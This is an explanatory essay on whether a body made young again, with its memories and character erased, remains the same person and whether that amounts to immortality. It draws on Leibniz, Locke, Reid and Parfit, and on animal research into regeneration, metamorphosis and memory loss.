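# Whether a rejuvenated body without its former mind is the same person, and whether that would be immortality

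## What does it mean to renew a body and lose the mind?

Philosophers who study personal identity try to work out what it takes for someone to go on existing over time. Suppose a treatment could keep a human body young indefinitely, but each renewal erased the person's memories, character and plans. Philosophers disagree about whether that person would still exist afterwards, and those who think so may still doubt that such an existence is worth having or counts as immortality.

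The problem is more than three hundred years old. John Locke held that a person's identity reaches back only as far as that person's consciousness of the past. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) replied in a long dialogue, *New Essays on Human Understanding* (2017, in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version), in which one speaker presents Locke's opinions and another, Theophilus, answers for Leibniz. In Book II, chapter i, section 12, Locke's spokesman imagines Castor and Pollux sharing one soul, which thinks in each body by turns while the other sleeps, and concludes that this soul would make two persons. Theophilus replies with a case he finds less fanciful, since people do sometimes forget everything. The 1896 translation, *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, keeps the name of his example, Sleidan, which Bennett leaves out. Theophilus asks whether such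 a man would be another man if he became young again and learned everything afresh.

Sleidan was a real person, a historian of the Reformation, but Leibniz added the return to youth. According to an old biographical dictionary, under *Sleidan, John*, his wife's death in 1555 left him deeply melancholy, and he lost his memory so completely that he did not know his own children. Some people blamed poison and others natural causes. He died at Strasbourg in October 1556, in his fiftieth year.

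Leibniz answers that the man would still be the same man, and concludes that memory is not what makes him so. His reason is that each soul keeps all its earlier impressions, so his answer does not cover a mind wiped clean. In the section just before, he has Theophilus say that no past thought can ever be entirely wiped out. Leibniz believed that besides the perceptions people notice, there are countless others too small, too numerous or too unvarying to notice. To hear the roar of the sea, for example, a listener must be affected a little by each wave, though nobody could pick out the noise of a single wave. Traces of a person's past are among these tiny perceptions. In the Preface, he says that they constitute the individual, even when that individual remembers nothing, because a superior mind could still read the earlier states in them.

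So the rejuvenated man still has his past in him but has lost access to it. The 1896 text adds that the right reminder could bring back many forgotten things long afterwards. Further on, in chapter xxvii, Locke's spokesman supposes a harder case, in which an immaterial being loses all sense of its past and can never retrieve it. Theophilus rejects this supposition because he holds that an immaterial being cannot lose all perception of its past existence. A renewal that rebuilt the mind from nothing would involve that total loss, which would remove the basis for Leibniz's answer. Anyone who thinks that memories depend on brain tissue, and that the tissue could lose them for good, therefore cannot simply adopt his verdict.

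Leibniz returns to the forgetful man in the same chapter. If the man forgot his whole past and had to be taught everything again, even his own name and how to read and write, he could still learn about his earlier life from other people. He would also keep his rights without having to inherit them from himself. Leibniz distinguishes real identity, which belongs to the lasting soul, from moral or personal identity, which makes someone answerable for the past and a fit subject of reward and punishment. He calls real identity "physical", in an old sense of the word that covers whatever is the case. Other people's testimony can help to establish moral identity. If a modern man had a soul that was once in Socrates, but no testimony or inner sign connected him to Socrates, then morally it would be as though he had never been Socrates. Leibniz considers what such survival would be worth elsewhere,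 in the story of a man who may become King of China if he forgets everything he has been.

### Four cases

"Losing the mind" covers losses of very different sizes, and a theory of survival may hold that a person survives one of them but not another. Four cases show the range. In each, the body stays alive and becomes or remains young, and nobody copies a mind or transplants a brain.

In the amnesia case, renewal destroys episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through. Character, general knowledge and skills remain. For example, a woman of eighty wakes with the body of a twenty-year-old. She can still speak Portuguese and play the cello, and she is as impatient as ever, but she doesn't remember her wedding or anything else that happened to her.

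In the erasure case, all memories, beliefs, traits and plans are destroyed, and no reminder could bring them back. The body can still think and learn, but somebody has to teach it to talk. After twenty years there will be an adult with her face and perhaps a very different language, temperament and ambitions. The case of Sleidan made young again looks the same from the outside, but on Leibniz's theory of traces it is closer to very deep amnesia.

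In the mindless case, the treatment keeps alive and young a body that never thinks or feels again. The closest real condition is an irreversible vegetative state, but the mindless case could last a thousand years.

In the gradual case, the mind is not lost at any single moment. Memory and character change little by little over a very long life, as they do over an ordinary one. At nine hundred, the woman remembers nothing of her first century and has none of the enthusiasms she had then, but in every decade she remembered much of the decade before.

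The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a case similar to erasure. A patient has a tumour that will be fatal unless surgeons replace the whole brain with a healthy donated one, an operation that will destroy the patient's memories, plans and preferences. The entry argues only that, while it may not be clear that the patient could survive this, it is not obvious that the patient could not. Erasure leaves the original brain in place, so someone who thinks the patient could survive with a donated brain because the rest of the body is enough should have less trouble accepting survival after erasure.

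### Two meanings of "the same person"

Two chairs from one factory may be exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, as the chair someone bought in 1990 may be the scratched and faded chair now in the attic. A thing can change a great deal in its qualities and still be numerically the same thing.

In ordinary speech, people confuse whether someone still exists with whether she is still the same sort of person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Her friends may wonder whether she is still the person she was. They take it for granted that Baffles existed before the change and exists now, and they want to know whether she has remained the same sort of person. Theories of persistence are attempts to answer the other question,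 whether she still exists at all, by stating persistence conditions, which are what it takes for a thing to go on existing from one time to another.

Olson and Witt (2020), in *Against Person Essentialism*, give the example of a friend called Sally, who has severe dementia and lives in an institution. A visitor might say "That's not the Sally I knew", but might say the same if Sally had had a stroke or were heavily sedated. As a statement about numerical identity, the remark would mean that the visitor had never met this resident before and that Sally was as gone as if she had died, which hardly any visitor means. Similarly, if a family looked at a body whose mind had been erased and said "he isn't himself any more", the remark would leave open whether they were grieving over a change in him or over his death.

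Philosophers usually ask what makes a person existing at one time and a person existing at another time one and the same person. Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as itself in different times and places, and most philosophers still use the word in roughly his sense. By that definition, the body in the mindless case is not a person after its renewal, so the usual question, which compares a person with a person, does not apply.

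According to the memory criterion, a past or future person is you if and only if one of you can remember an experience the other has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not rule out surviving in a vegetative state, where there is no remembering, because the criterion covers only persons. It settles which later person you are, but leaves open that you could go on existing as something that is not a person, even a corpse. No one who holds the memory criterion would welcome that. To rule it out, they have to answer the wider question of what a being that is now a person needs in order to exist in the past or future, whether or not it is a person then.

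The narrow and wide questions are equivalent only if nothing that is a person could exist without being one, a view called person essentialism. Being a student is not essential in this way, since students graduate and continue to exist, and Olson and Witt doubt that being a person is either. Someone with severe dementia may no longer have the intelligence and self-consciousness that Locke's definition requires, but still has some memories, preferences and tastes that derive from earlier ones through the same nervous system. On almost any psychological theory of survival, this is enough for the person to have survived. A philosopher who accepts such a theory therefore cannot consistently accept person essentialism, although many have held both. Olson and Witt admit that a theory could be designed to avoid this conflict, for instance by counting only the mental features that require self-consciousness.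 But such a theory would imply that the resident in the institution is a stranger to Sally's friends, which Olson and Witt think only a very tough-minded metaphysician could believe.

The erasure case needs the wide question too. On the day after renewal, the body has no language, no beliefs and no conception of itself. Olson and Witt count a sleeping adult as self-conscious because the adult has the ability even while not using it, whereas an embryo has only the capacity to develop it. A newly erased body is more like the embryo in this respect. Twenty years later there will be an educated adult who is a person by anyone's standard. The narrow question would therefore not apply for the first months or years but would apply later, and it is hard to believe that anyone's survival depends on how far the new education has progressed.

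What makes someone the same person is also different from the evidence others use to identify them. Neighbours could vouch for Leibniz's rejuvenated man, and a clinic could check his fingerprints against its records to show whose body had come in for treatment. But a person could survive without fingers, and a stranger could in principle have matching prints, so survival does not consist in having those prints.

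### What "immortality" can mean

"Immortality" is as loose a word as "same". In its most modest sense, it describes a body that does not age. *The Science of Immortality* (Cholbi, 2018), a review of research funded by the John Templeton Foundation, sets out two technical routes to such a body. Genetic technology might halt or counteract ageing, or doctors might keep repairing the damage, as a mechanic keeps an old car running by replacing worn parts. Some animals may already have such bodies. One group in the same programme studied how the hydra, a simple water creature, avoids ageing.

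Bodily renewal offers at most a life with no fixed limit, because an ageless body can still drown, starve or burn. Neither of these technologies would make anyone immortal in the much stronger sense of being unable to die.

Neither sense specifies whose life it is. Gabriel Andrade's encyclopedia article *Immortality* defines the word as the indefinite continuation of a person's existence, and distinguishes this from an afterlife, which might end. Medical immortality would be the reverse, an endless life that doesn't follow a death. Cholbi calls conceptions of this kind personal, because they require that whatever lasts be numerically identical to us. A corpse remains after every ordinary death, but few people would say that it is the person who died. The same question is harder to answer about a mindless body that is still warm and breathing.

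Symbolic conceptions of immortality, as Cholbi describes them, count people as immortal if their achievements or the causes they cared about live on. The philosopher Mark Johnston doubts that people have lasting identities. But he holds that the morally good survive death in "the onward rush of humankind", because they have come to give other people's interests the same weight as their own. Neither kind of immortality depends on the body staying young.

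Leibniz required more than personal survival for immortality. He held that animal and human souls both exist forever and remain numerically the same, but that only human souls are immortal, because only they also keep a moral identity that is apparent to themselves. Without this, he thought, a soul could not be the proper object of reward or punishment. A person who lived through repeated erasures might therefore satisfy the personal conception of immortality but not Leibniz's, unless the testimony of others could supply what was missing each time.

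### Existence, psychological sameness and value

Each of the four cases raises three questions. Would the person who went in for renewal still exist afterwards? Would they keep enough of their memories, beliefs and character to be psychologically who they were? And would they have had reason beforehand to want the renewal?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone might hold that a woman survives erasure, that nothing of her psychology is left, and that erasure gave her no more to look forward to than death would. Someone else might agree on the first two points and still think she had a selfish reason to care whether the renewed body would be in pain. Philosophers call the third question the question of what matters in survival, meaning what gives a person reason for special concern about some future being. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose work shaped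 much of the modern debate, thought that what matters is a strong enough psychological link to the future being, even if that being is someone else. He rejected the natural assumption that identity by itself provides the reason, so that I care about tomorrow's headache in a particular way because it will be mine.

There are several kinds of theory about what it takes for a person to continue existing. Psychological-continuity theorists hold that people survive by passing on their mental features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of this view. Direct mental links, such as a lasting belief or a memory of an experience, are called psychological connectedness. Overlapping chains of these links form psychological continuity, which can join two times that share no direct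 link. Brute-physical theorists hold that survival consists in a physical relation with no mental element, such as having the same living body. Most are animalists, who believe that each of us is a human organism. Others combine the two approaches, either requiring both kinds of continuity or accepting one without the other. Anticriterialists treat mental and physical continuity as evidence of survival but deny that survival must meet any informative set of conditions. Those who side with Leibniz hold that a person lasts as long as an immaterial soul does.

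## Would making a body young erase what its brain has stored?

The amnesia and erasure cases both assume that a treatment that makes a body young also destroys memories, but nothing in the biology of ageing requires this. Memories seem to depend on particular groups of nerve cells and the connections between them. A treatment that left these alone would probably preserve the memories, but rebuilding the cells and connections could erase a great deal. Nobody has rebuilt a human brain, but some animals break down and rebuild their own bodies, and a few experimenters have tested what those animals remember afterwards.

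### A jellyfish that grows young

The best-known example is *Turritopsis dohrnii*, a jellyfish about 4.5 millimetres across. According to the Natural History Museum in London, an injured or starving adult shrinks, reabsorbs its tentacles and loses the ability to swim. It settles on the seafloor as a blob, or cyst. Over the next 24 to 36 hours, the cyst turns into a polyp, the earlier stage from which adult jellyfish normally develop. The mature polyp then buds off new adults that are genetically identical to the old one.

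The cells change type along the way. *Transcriptome Characterization of Reverse Development in Turritopsis dohrnii* (Matsumoto, Piraino and Miglietta, 2019) describes the cyst as a cluster of cells with little specialisation. In it, the adult's specialised cells give way to those of a polyp. A 2026 review, *Rejuvenation in invertebrates and their relevance for ageing biology*, reports that the same animal can go through this many times without any noticeable limit, and that comb jellies and some worms can also return to earlier stages. The Japanese scientist Shin Kubota, who has kept *Turritopsis* since the 1990s, saw captive colonies rejuvenate up to ten times in two years, but the animals can still be eaten by fish, turtles and sea slugs.

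This is the most thorough kind of bodily renewal, and it raises the question of whether the renewed jellyfish is the same animal. But we can learn almost nothing about memory from it, because the jellyfish has no brain. The review *Nontraditional systems in aging research* describes the nervous system of hydrozoans, the group that includes this jellyfish, as primitive. If a human body renewed itself in the same way, the neurons would turn into other kinds of cell and the brain would have to develop again from the beginning, so what it had stored would be erased.

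### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Planarian flatworms have a brain of about 10,000 to 12,000 neurons, and a worm that loses its head can regrow it, including the brain, in about a week. From the 1950s, the psychologist James McConnell and others reported that worms regrown from the tails of trained animals remembered their training. Some laboratories confirmed this but others could not, and most researchers gave up on the question.

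Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, revisited memory in planarian worms, using a camera and a computer in place of a human observer. For ten days they kept one group of worms in rough-floored dishes and another in smooth dishes, and fed both on liver. They then tested each worm alone in a rough-floored dish, with a smear of liver in one quarter under a strong blue light. Planarians avoid light, but a worm that recognises its surroundings should enter the light sooner. The computer measured how long each worm took to spend three minutes in a row in the lit quarter.

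Some of the worms kept their heads. The experimenters decapitated others, cutting far enough back to leave no brain tissue, and tested them once their heads had regrown. These were the median times, in minutes:

| Worms tested | Kept on rough floor | Kept on smooth floor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, 4 days after training | 6.6 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Intact, 12–15 days after training | 5.0 | 7.0 | Yes |
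| Regrown heads | 10.2 | 10.3 | No |
| Regrown heads, after a refresher | 7.2 | 8.3 | Yes |

The refresher was a single feeding session on the rough floor for both groups, four days before the test. In the test, 79.5% of the 106 worms that had known the rough floor before losing their heads fed within eight minutes, compared with 64.5% of the 104 that had not. Psychologists use the term "savings" for this pattern, in which an animal shows no sign of remembering something but relearns it faster than an animal learning it for the first time.

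Tufts University's *Flatworms Lose Their Heads but Not Their Memories* (2013) overstates the result. Without the refresher, there was no significant effect. With it, the difference in feeding times had a p-value of 0.027 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have roughly doubled that to just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the difference in the share of worms feeding within eight minutes was stronger (p = 0.013). The outcome also depended on how hungry the worms were. Shomrat and Levin suggest that experience had altered something in the body, perhaps the stem cells that build the new brain, but they could not completely rule out changes in the nerves remaining in the tail.

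Two papers from 2026 offer conflicting evidence. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) tried to teach intact worms to react to a light that came just before an electric shock, the standard method in McConnell's day. The worms learned nothing. When three people scored the same videos by eye, all three marked only 28% of the body contractions that at least one of them had marked, which casts doubt on decades of hand-scored results. However, Kelso and colleagues did not repeat the rough-floor test, and they used other species.

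In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026) report evidence that a memory can survive the loss of the brain. They used sugar to train 15 planarians to prefer a smooth floor, which these worms normally like less than a rough one. They then cut each worm in two and placed the pieces on the rough side of a dish. Within half an hour, 27 of the 30 pieces, including brainless tails, had moved to the smooth side. Most pieces of untrained worms went the other way. The result is striking if it holds up, but an earlier training schedule had produced no significant preference, and the test of worms with regrown heads began with only six sugar-trained animals.

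If some memory does survive in a worm's tail, it survives because the tail does. Even on a generous reading, the regrown worms kept only enough to relearn the feel of a floor more quickly, which is much less than remembering an event such as a wedding.

### What a moth keeps from its life as a caterpillar

Metamorphosis rewires much of a caterpillar's brain as it becomes a moth. In *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis* (2008), Blackiston, Casey and Weiss trained tobacco hornworm caterpillars by giving them a mild shock just after a whiff of ethyl acetate, a strong-smelling solvent. They then put each caterpillar in a Y-shaped tube with the smell in one arm and plain air in the other. Of 41 caterpillars trained in their last stage before pupation, 78% chose plain air. About a month later, as adult moths, 77% of the 27 tested still did. Insects that had experienced only the smell, only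 the shock or neither chose at random.

The experimenters also tested whether the moths, instead of remembering the smell, were reacting to traces of the chemical left on the pupal case as they emerged. They washed the pupae of trained caterpillars, and the moths still avoided the smell. They then smeared the chemical on the pupae of untrained caterpillars, and those moths did not avoid it.

The caterpillars' age at training made a difference. Those trained two stages earlier still avoided the smell just before pupation, but the 15 tested as moths did not. Blackiston and colleagues think the mushroom bodies, the part of an insect's brain where it forms such associations, may be involved. In fruit flies, early-forming neurons there lose their branches during metamorphosis and grow new ones, while some later-forming neurons keep theirs. If hornworms develop in a similar way, the late lesson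 lasted because the neurons that stored it kept their branches. This is only a reasonable guess, because so few early-trained moths were tested.

Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, tested whether fruit flies also keep memories through metamorphosis. Larvae that had five spaced lessons pairing a smell with a shock remembered them five hours later, but showed no sign of the memory as adults. When the researchers used a genetic change to stop the early-forming neurons from losing their branches, the memory still disappeared. An earlier study had reported that fruit flies do remember, and Poppinga and colleagues concede that a memory might have lasted briefly after the flies emerged and faded before the test. They attribute the loss to metamorphosis breaking every connection in the fly's learning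 circuit between the cells that bring signals in and the cells that carry them out, so that saving one kind of neuron is not enough. The moth and fly results are compatible if hornworms keep some of the connections that flies lose, but nobody has traced the hornworm's neurons to find out.

### New neurons can cost old memories

Mammals have nothing like metamorphosis, but the hippocampus, which is needed for forming memories of places and events, keeps adding neurons after birth. Young animals add many more neurons there than old ones do, so a treatment that made the brain young might well raise the rate again.

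That could harm existing memories. In *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy* (2014), Akers, Martinez-Canabal and colleagues gave adult mice shocks in a particular chamber, so that the mice would freeze in fear when they returned to it. Some of the mice then had a running wheel in their cage, and running increases the birth of neurons. Six weeks later, the runners froze less than the mice without a wheel.

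Running affects mice in many other ways, so the experimenters checked whether the new neurons were causing the forgetting. Mice that ran only before the training remembered normally. In mice with a genetic change that let a drug kill their dividing cells, running no longer produced extra neurons or caused forgetting. Drugs that promote the birth of neurons caused forgetting without any running, and so did deleting a gene that holds back cell division. Infant mice, which produce new neurons quickly, usually forget such a lesson within a week, but they forgot less when the experimenters slowed that production. This is much stronger evidence than the flatworm work, because several independent methods of changing the birth rate of neurons all changed forgetting in the predicted direction. Scott, Terstege and colleagues extended the finding to rats in *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of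 multiple types of memory in the rat* (2021).

The likely mechanism is competition between new and old connections. The review *Engram neurons* explains that new neurons connect to the surrounding cells, and these connections sometimes replace existing ones. The circuit that held a memory then no longer responds as it did when the memory formed.

Of the four cases, this most resembles the amnesia case, because the loss is selective. Running did not make the mice forget a taste they had learned to avoid, a kind of memory that doesn't depend on the hippocampus. But the loss is much milder here. More intense training protected the fear memory, and according to the review *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons*, extra neurons disrupt recent memories and spare older ones. On this evidence, a woman of eighty with a rejuvenated hippocampus might forget events from the past few weeks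 and still remember her wedding.

Some of the memories the mice seemed to have lost may still have been in their brains. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* describes experiments in which researchers labelled the neurons that were active while an infant mouse learned something, then used light to reactivate those neurons when the mouse was an adult. The apparently forgotten memory came back. These mice seem to have been in the position of Leibniz's rejuvenated man, with the light serving as the reminder.

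### Resetting the age of brain cells

Researchers are working on two different ways to make an old human brain younger. One is to rejuvenate the cells it already has. Chemical tags on a cell's DNA help determine which of its genes are active, and the pattern of tags changes with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka identified four genes that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can become almost any type of cell. *Partial Reprogramming of the Aging Neurogenic Niche* (Xu, Ramirez-Matias and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the four genes stay on, the cell loses many signs of age but also loses its identity. In partial reprogramming, the genes are on only briefly, or only in certain cells, so that a cell can become younger and remain a skin cell or a neuron.

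Getting the dose of reprogramming wrong is dangerous. According to the 2026 review *Partial Reprogramming Is Conserved from Insect to Mammal*, mice in early experiments grew tumours made of cells that had lost their identity, while shorter pulses lengthened the lives of prematurely ageing mice without causing cancer.

The same difference in dose probably determines what happens to memories. A neuron that reverted to a stem cell would lose its branches, and with them its part in any memory, but one that only had its tags reset could keep all its connections. Antón-Fernández, Roldán-Lázaro and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo cyclic overexpression of Yamanaka factors restricted to neurons*, found that neurons in the cortex of aged mice kept their identity when the genes were on, and that memory improved only when the genes were turned on and off in cycles.

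The most direct evidence comes from a team led by Johannes Gräff at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, which published its results in *Neuron* in February 2026. EPFL's *Rejuvenating neurons restores learning and memory in mice* describes how the team injected mice with viruses carrying two pieces of genetic machinery. One marked engram cells, the neurons that became active while a mouse was learning something, and the other could briefly turn on three of Yamanaka's genes in those cells. In old mice, briefly turning on the genes in engram cells of the hippocampus brought memory back to about the level of young animals. Doing the same in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, restored memories that the mice had formed weeks earlier. The treated cells kept their identity as neurons. In mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease, the treatment improved learning and long-term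 memory for places.

The prefrontal result matters most here because the team rejuvenated the cells that carried a memory, and the memory became easier to recall. Some biologists suspect that the chemical tags on DNA help to store memories. If so, resetting the tags could erase a memory even with every connection intact. The memories this team tested were not erased. But the team treated a small number of neurons, the memories were weeks old, and nobody knows whether the same would hold for a whole human brain with eighty years of memories.

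Other results are more mixed. *In vivo neuron-specific expression of C. elegans reprogramming factor orthologs* (Toraason, Kaletsky and Murphy, 2024) reports that switching on the equivalent genes in the neurons of ageing roundworms did not improve the worms' short-term memory. *In Vivo Reprogramming Ameliorates Aging Features in Dentate Gyrus Cells* (Rodríguez-Matellán, Alcazar and colleagues, 2020) reports that mice had better memory after reprogramming, but also more cells with the markers of newborn neurons in the hippocampus. If Akers and colleagues are right, those extra neurons could help a mouse learn new things but make it worse at keeping what it learned shortly before the treatment. All of these memory experiments used animals.

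### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The other approach is to replace old brain tissue with new. Its best-known advocate, Jean Hébert, thinks people could defeat death by replacing all their body parts, including the brain, according to MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little*. He concentrates on the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that handles perception, movement and decisions.

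Fight Aging!'s *Towards Progressive Replacement of the Aging Neocortex*, a post on a blog that supports such research, points out that when a tumour grows slowly, the neocortex can often form new networks to take over from the tissue it is losing. A stroke destroys tissue at once, and the abilities that depended on it are lost. So if surgeons replaced old tissue with young tissue a little at a time, the rest of the brain might have time to start using each new piece before they replaced the next.

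Memories are much less certain to move over than abilities. An ability such as speech can come back through practice, because the patient hears other people talking every day. A woman's memory of her wedding has no such outside source except, at best, photographs and other people's stories, so it would have to pass to the rest of the brain before surgeons removed the old tissue. If memories did pass across in time, the result would be a young brain with an old mind. If only abilities did, each operation would take away a few more memories, and after enough of them the patient would be in something like the gradual case, but through years of surgery instead of centuries of forgetting. Replacing the whole neocortex in one operation would come close to erasure. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person could survive the replacement of brain tissue even with every memory intact.

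Shomrat and Levin had this kind of treatment in mind when they trained their flatworms. They ask what would happen to the personality of an adult with decades of memories if the descendants of implanted stem cells repopulated the brain. Their experiment on worms cannot answer that question, and no human patient has yet had their brain repopulated this way.

Hébert now manages FRONT, a five-year brain repair programme at ARPA-H, an American government agency for ambitious medical research. The programme aims to treat stroke, injury and degenerative disease, not old age. In ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*, Hébert says that no existing technology can repair damaged neocortex and restore its connections and functions. The agency has chosen a team led by Sophrosyne Biosciences to grow grafts from adult cells, and plans to measure how well the grafts integrate, whether they form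 the normal layers of the neocortex, and whether patients' lost functions return. A patient could do well on all three measures and still have lost the memories that the old tissue held.

Human trials are some way off. FRONT is meant to spend its five years preparing for them. In a separate 2026 call for proposals, ARPA-H asks surgical teams to work on adult animals and show that grafts develop a blood supply within 48 hours and survive for at least 21 days, according to EverGlade's *ARPA-H's BRAINS Initiative to Advance Functional Brain Tissue Repair*.

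## If memory and character make us who we are, does anyone survive?

If a treatment erased everything stored in a patient's brain, a psychological-continuity theorist would normally conclude that the patient no longer existed, however healthy the body looked. The theorist would be much less worried by a treatment that destroyed only episodic memory. This theory goes back to a chapter that Locke added to his main philosophical work in 1694, and later philosophers developed it into its present form to fix faults that critics had found.

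### The man and the person

Locke thought that what makes a thing the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. A lump of matter is the same lump only while it keeps the same atoms. An oak gains and loses matter as it grows, but it remains the same oak because a single life continues throughout. Animals last in the same way, and so do human beings, whom Locke calls "men" in *An essay concerning human understanding*. He did not think that a man has to be rational. He retells a story about an old parrot in Brazil that answered a prince's questions sensibly, and argues that even if the story is true, people would call the creature a rational parrot, not a man.

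Persons last in a different way, through consciousness. Locke defined a person as a being that can think of itself as the same thing at different times. It does this through consciousness, so he concluded that a person's identity reaches exactly as far as that consciousness does. Either the man or the person can therefore continue without the other. In Locke's best-known example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has left, and brings with it the prince's consciousness of his past life. Locke says everyone can see that this would be the same person as the prince, answerable only for what the prince did. But he would be the same man as the cobbler, and everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

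In that story the mind survives and changes bodies. Locke also considers a case in which the mind is lost but the soul remains. The soul loses its past for good and so is "beginning a new account from a new period", which is the supposition that Leibniz refused to grant. Locke concludes that the soul would then belong to a different person. He asks his readers to imagine that their own souls were once in Nestor or Thersites at the siege of Troy. If they are conscious of nothing that either man did, they can no more regard those actions as their own than the actions of anyone else who ever lived.

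Locke also anticipates the obvious objection that if I permanently forget part of my past, I am still the one who lived it. He replies that "I" here refers only to the man, which people overlook because they usually assume that the same man is the same person. But if one man had two separate consciousnesses at different times, and neither had any access to the other, he would be two persons. As support, Locke cites the law, which did not punish a madman for what he had done while sane, and the everyday remark that someone is "not himself".

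On this account, the same man or woman leaves the clinic after an erasure, but the person who went in is gone. Locke would have to say the same about the amnesia case, because the woman who still plays the cello is conscious of nothing she did before her renewal. If she had committed a theft at seventy-nine, punishing her for it after the renewal would, for Locke, be no different from creating a being that was miserable from the start. He accepts that courts may punish drunkards for things they don't remember, but only because drunkards cannot prove they have forgotten. That reason may not apply to a renewed patient, who could ask the clinic to testify to her memory loss.

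It is less clear whether Locke thought of the man and the person as one thing or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes a long dispute about this. Some scholars think he was a relativist about identity, for whom the question "Is this the same?" has no answer until someone specifies the same what. On that reading, a single being leaves the clinic, the same human being as before but a different person, and there is no further question about whether she still exists. Others think he took a person to be distinct from the human being who houses that person, in which case one could survive a renewal that destroyed the other.

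### What is wrong with memory alone

Later readers took Locke to hold the memory criterion, which ties being the same person to remembering. He may not have held it, since he wrote about consciousness and discussed forgetting at some length. The philosopher Margaret Atherton reads him as saying that a person is a single centre of consciousness, which lasts much as an animal's life does. Perhaps such a centre could outlast complete forgetting, but that is hard to reconcile with his verdict on the soul that has lost its past. His critics attacked the memory criterion, whether or not he held it.

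The most famous attack came from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid in 1785. In *Memory*, he imagines an officer at three stages of life. As a boy, he is beaten at school for robbing an orchard. As a young soldier, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the beating. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has entirely forgotten the beating. By the memory criterion, the general is the young soldier and the young soldier is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

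Reid drew another consequence from Locke's view that applies closely to bodily renewal. If losing all memory of one's past makes a new person, then a thinking being that lost its memory twenty times would be twenty different persons. Reid thought this result was strange and that Locke's readers should find it hard to accept. For Reid a person is a thinking being, so it is a contradiction to say that the thinking being continues while the person stops existing. A psychological-continuity theorist has to accept Reid's result for twenty successive erasures.

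The other classic objection is that the memory criterion is circular. Butler argued in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person, so it cannot be what makes one the same person. Schechtman (2024) gives an example in *Personal identity and mental time travel*. If she sincerely claimed to remember leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings, most people would say that she only seemed to remember it, because she is not William the Conqueror. But then we have to know who she is before we can tell whether her memory is genuine, and the memory criterion was supposed to determine who she is.

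This objection helps the renewed patient less than it may appear to because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it counts against the claim that memory is sufficient for survival. The claim that threatens someone facing erasure is that memory is necessary, so that nobody could survive without being able to remember anything, and that claim isn't circular. Butler rejected it too. He argued that a living being that did something in the past really did it, and forgetting cannot change what happened. That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the dispute is over whether the being now learning to talk in the clinic is the person who married in Lisbon sixty years ago.

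### Chains and quasi-memories

Linking memories together can resolve the problem of Reid's officer. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says that memory is continuous between two times if an overlapping chain of direct memories joins them. The general does not remember the beating, but he remembers a time when he still remembered it. Most people over twenty-three have a chain reaching back twenty years, because on each day in between they remembered some of the previous day's experiences. An editor's note in the modern text of Reid suggests that Locke may have assumed something like this, and that Reid was uncharitable in supposing otherwise.

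Chains of memory cannot help in the amnesia case. The general is linked to the boy through the young soldier, who remembers the orchard. But on the morning after her renewal, the woman of eighty remembers nothing from any earlier day, so no intermediate stage connects her to her past. If memory were all that counted, she would be as cut off from her earlier life as someone who had also lost their character and knowledge.

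The usual answer to circularity is quasi-memory, a concept the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced in *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970). When you remember an event, your present knowledge corresponds to an earlier state in which you saw it or were otherwise directly aware of it. Quasi-memory drops the requirement that the earlier state was yours. You quasi-remember an event if someone was aware of it and your apparent memory comes from that awareness in an appropriate way. Ordinary memory is the special case in which that someone was you. If you quasi-remember doing something, as *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006) explains, you can infer that somebody did it but not that you did. A definition of personal identity can therefore use quasi-memory without assuming that the person remembering is the person who had the experience.

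The requirement about causes is needed to exclude accurate impressions of the past that are not memories. Parfit imagines a climber who falls and is unconscious for a while. His companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, and his impression is accurate, but it comes from what his companion told him and so is not a memory. Similarly, if the renewed woman's children showed her films of her wedding until she could picture the day through her own eyes, she would still not remember it, though Leibniz might have accepted the films as testimony.

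### From memory to the whole mind

Even with both repairs, a theory built on memory alone gives absurd results about sleep. Dreamless sleep contains no experiences to remember, so no chain of memory connects you to the person who was asleep in your bed. The theory therefore implies that you did not exist during that time and that the sleeper was someone else.

Shoemaker avoided this in 1984 by replacing memory with a broader kind of causal dependence. On his account, a later being is psychologically connected with you as you are now if its mental states are largely caused, in the right way, by your current ones. Remembering an experience is one such connection, and continuing to hold a belief is another. For example, the woman believes this morning that Lisbon is in Portugal because she believed it last night and kept believing it in her sleep. Two beings are psychologically continuous if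 a chain of such connections joins their mental states, so the sleeper in your bed counts as you.

Shoemaker also argued that his view follows from functionalism, the theory that a state's typical causes and effects make it a belief or a pain. Olson (2002), in *What does Functionalism Tell Us about Personal Identity?*, replies that the argument has surprising consequences, including that no organism could have mental properties. Animalists emphasize this difficulty.

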